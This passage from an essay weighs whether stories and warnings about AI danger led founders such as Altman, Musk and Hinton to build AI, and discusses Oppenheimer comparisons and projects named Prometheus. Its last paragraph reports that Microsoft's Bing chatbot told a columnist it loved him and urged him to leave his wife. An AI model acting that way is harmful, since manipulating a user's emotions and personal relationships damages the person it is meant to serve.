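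Altman's account is plausible, but he had a motive to tease a critic, and he credits Yudkowsky's arguments rather than the old tales. In these statements, only Musk mentions a film or a demon. The other founders cite a danger that someone could learn about as easily from Wiener's arithmetic as from Frankenstein.

Testimony also can't show what caused these decisions. People explain their choices in ways that suit them, and founding a company to protect humanity sounds better than founding one for money. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence than a later recollection because he wrote it privately and before OpenAI existed. But he was seeking support from a very rich man who was known to fear AI.

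We also hear mainly from the people who went on to build AI. Millions of people saw *The Terminator* and never started an AI company, and some who read about the dangers presumably chose another career. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require comparing people who encountered them with similar people who did not. People who are already fascinated by AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the interest may have come first.

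The warnings may have affected who built AI and how soon more than whether it was built at all. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI began, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Someone would probably have built a capable chatbot without Altman, though perhaps later.

### Oppenheimer and the name Prometheus

AI developers often compare themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin called their 2005 biography of him *American Prometheus*, and Christopher Nolan based his 2023 film *Oppenheimer* on it. In March 2023, Altman told the *New York Times* that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, and paraphrased him as saying that technology happens because it is possible. That July, the newspaper reported that some Anthropic employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers.

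Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to quote Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. This explanation is easier to believe than a wish to save the world because it is less flattering, and it doesn't require a myth. Fear of a rival also motivates AI developers, as it did the many physicists who joined the atomic bomb project because they thought Germany might build a bomb first.

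Altman seems to think that stories recruit people. After Nolan's *Oppenheimer* came out, he posted that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. He thought *The Social Network*, a film about the founding of Facebook, had managed this for start-up founders. Neither film makes its hero's life look happy, so a cautionary tale may attract people to what it warns against, though this rests only on Altman's impression.

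Companies have also named projects after Prometheus. In February 2023 Microsoft used the name for the system that connected its Bing search engine to an OpenAI model. Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta was building a giant data centre called Prometheus in Ohio, and in November the *New York Times* reported that Jeff Bezos would help to run an AI company called Project Prometheus. These names are poor evidence that the myth drew anyone into AI, because people choose a name after they have decided to build something. Meta called its next data centre Hyperion, after another Titan, which suggests that the theme was Titans in general rather than the Prometheus myth.

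Within ten days of its launch, Microsoft's Prometheus chatbot had told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited each conversation to five questions. Articles about the episode spread across the web, where companies collect text to train their next models.
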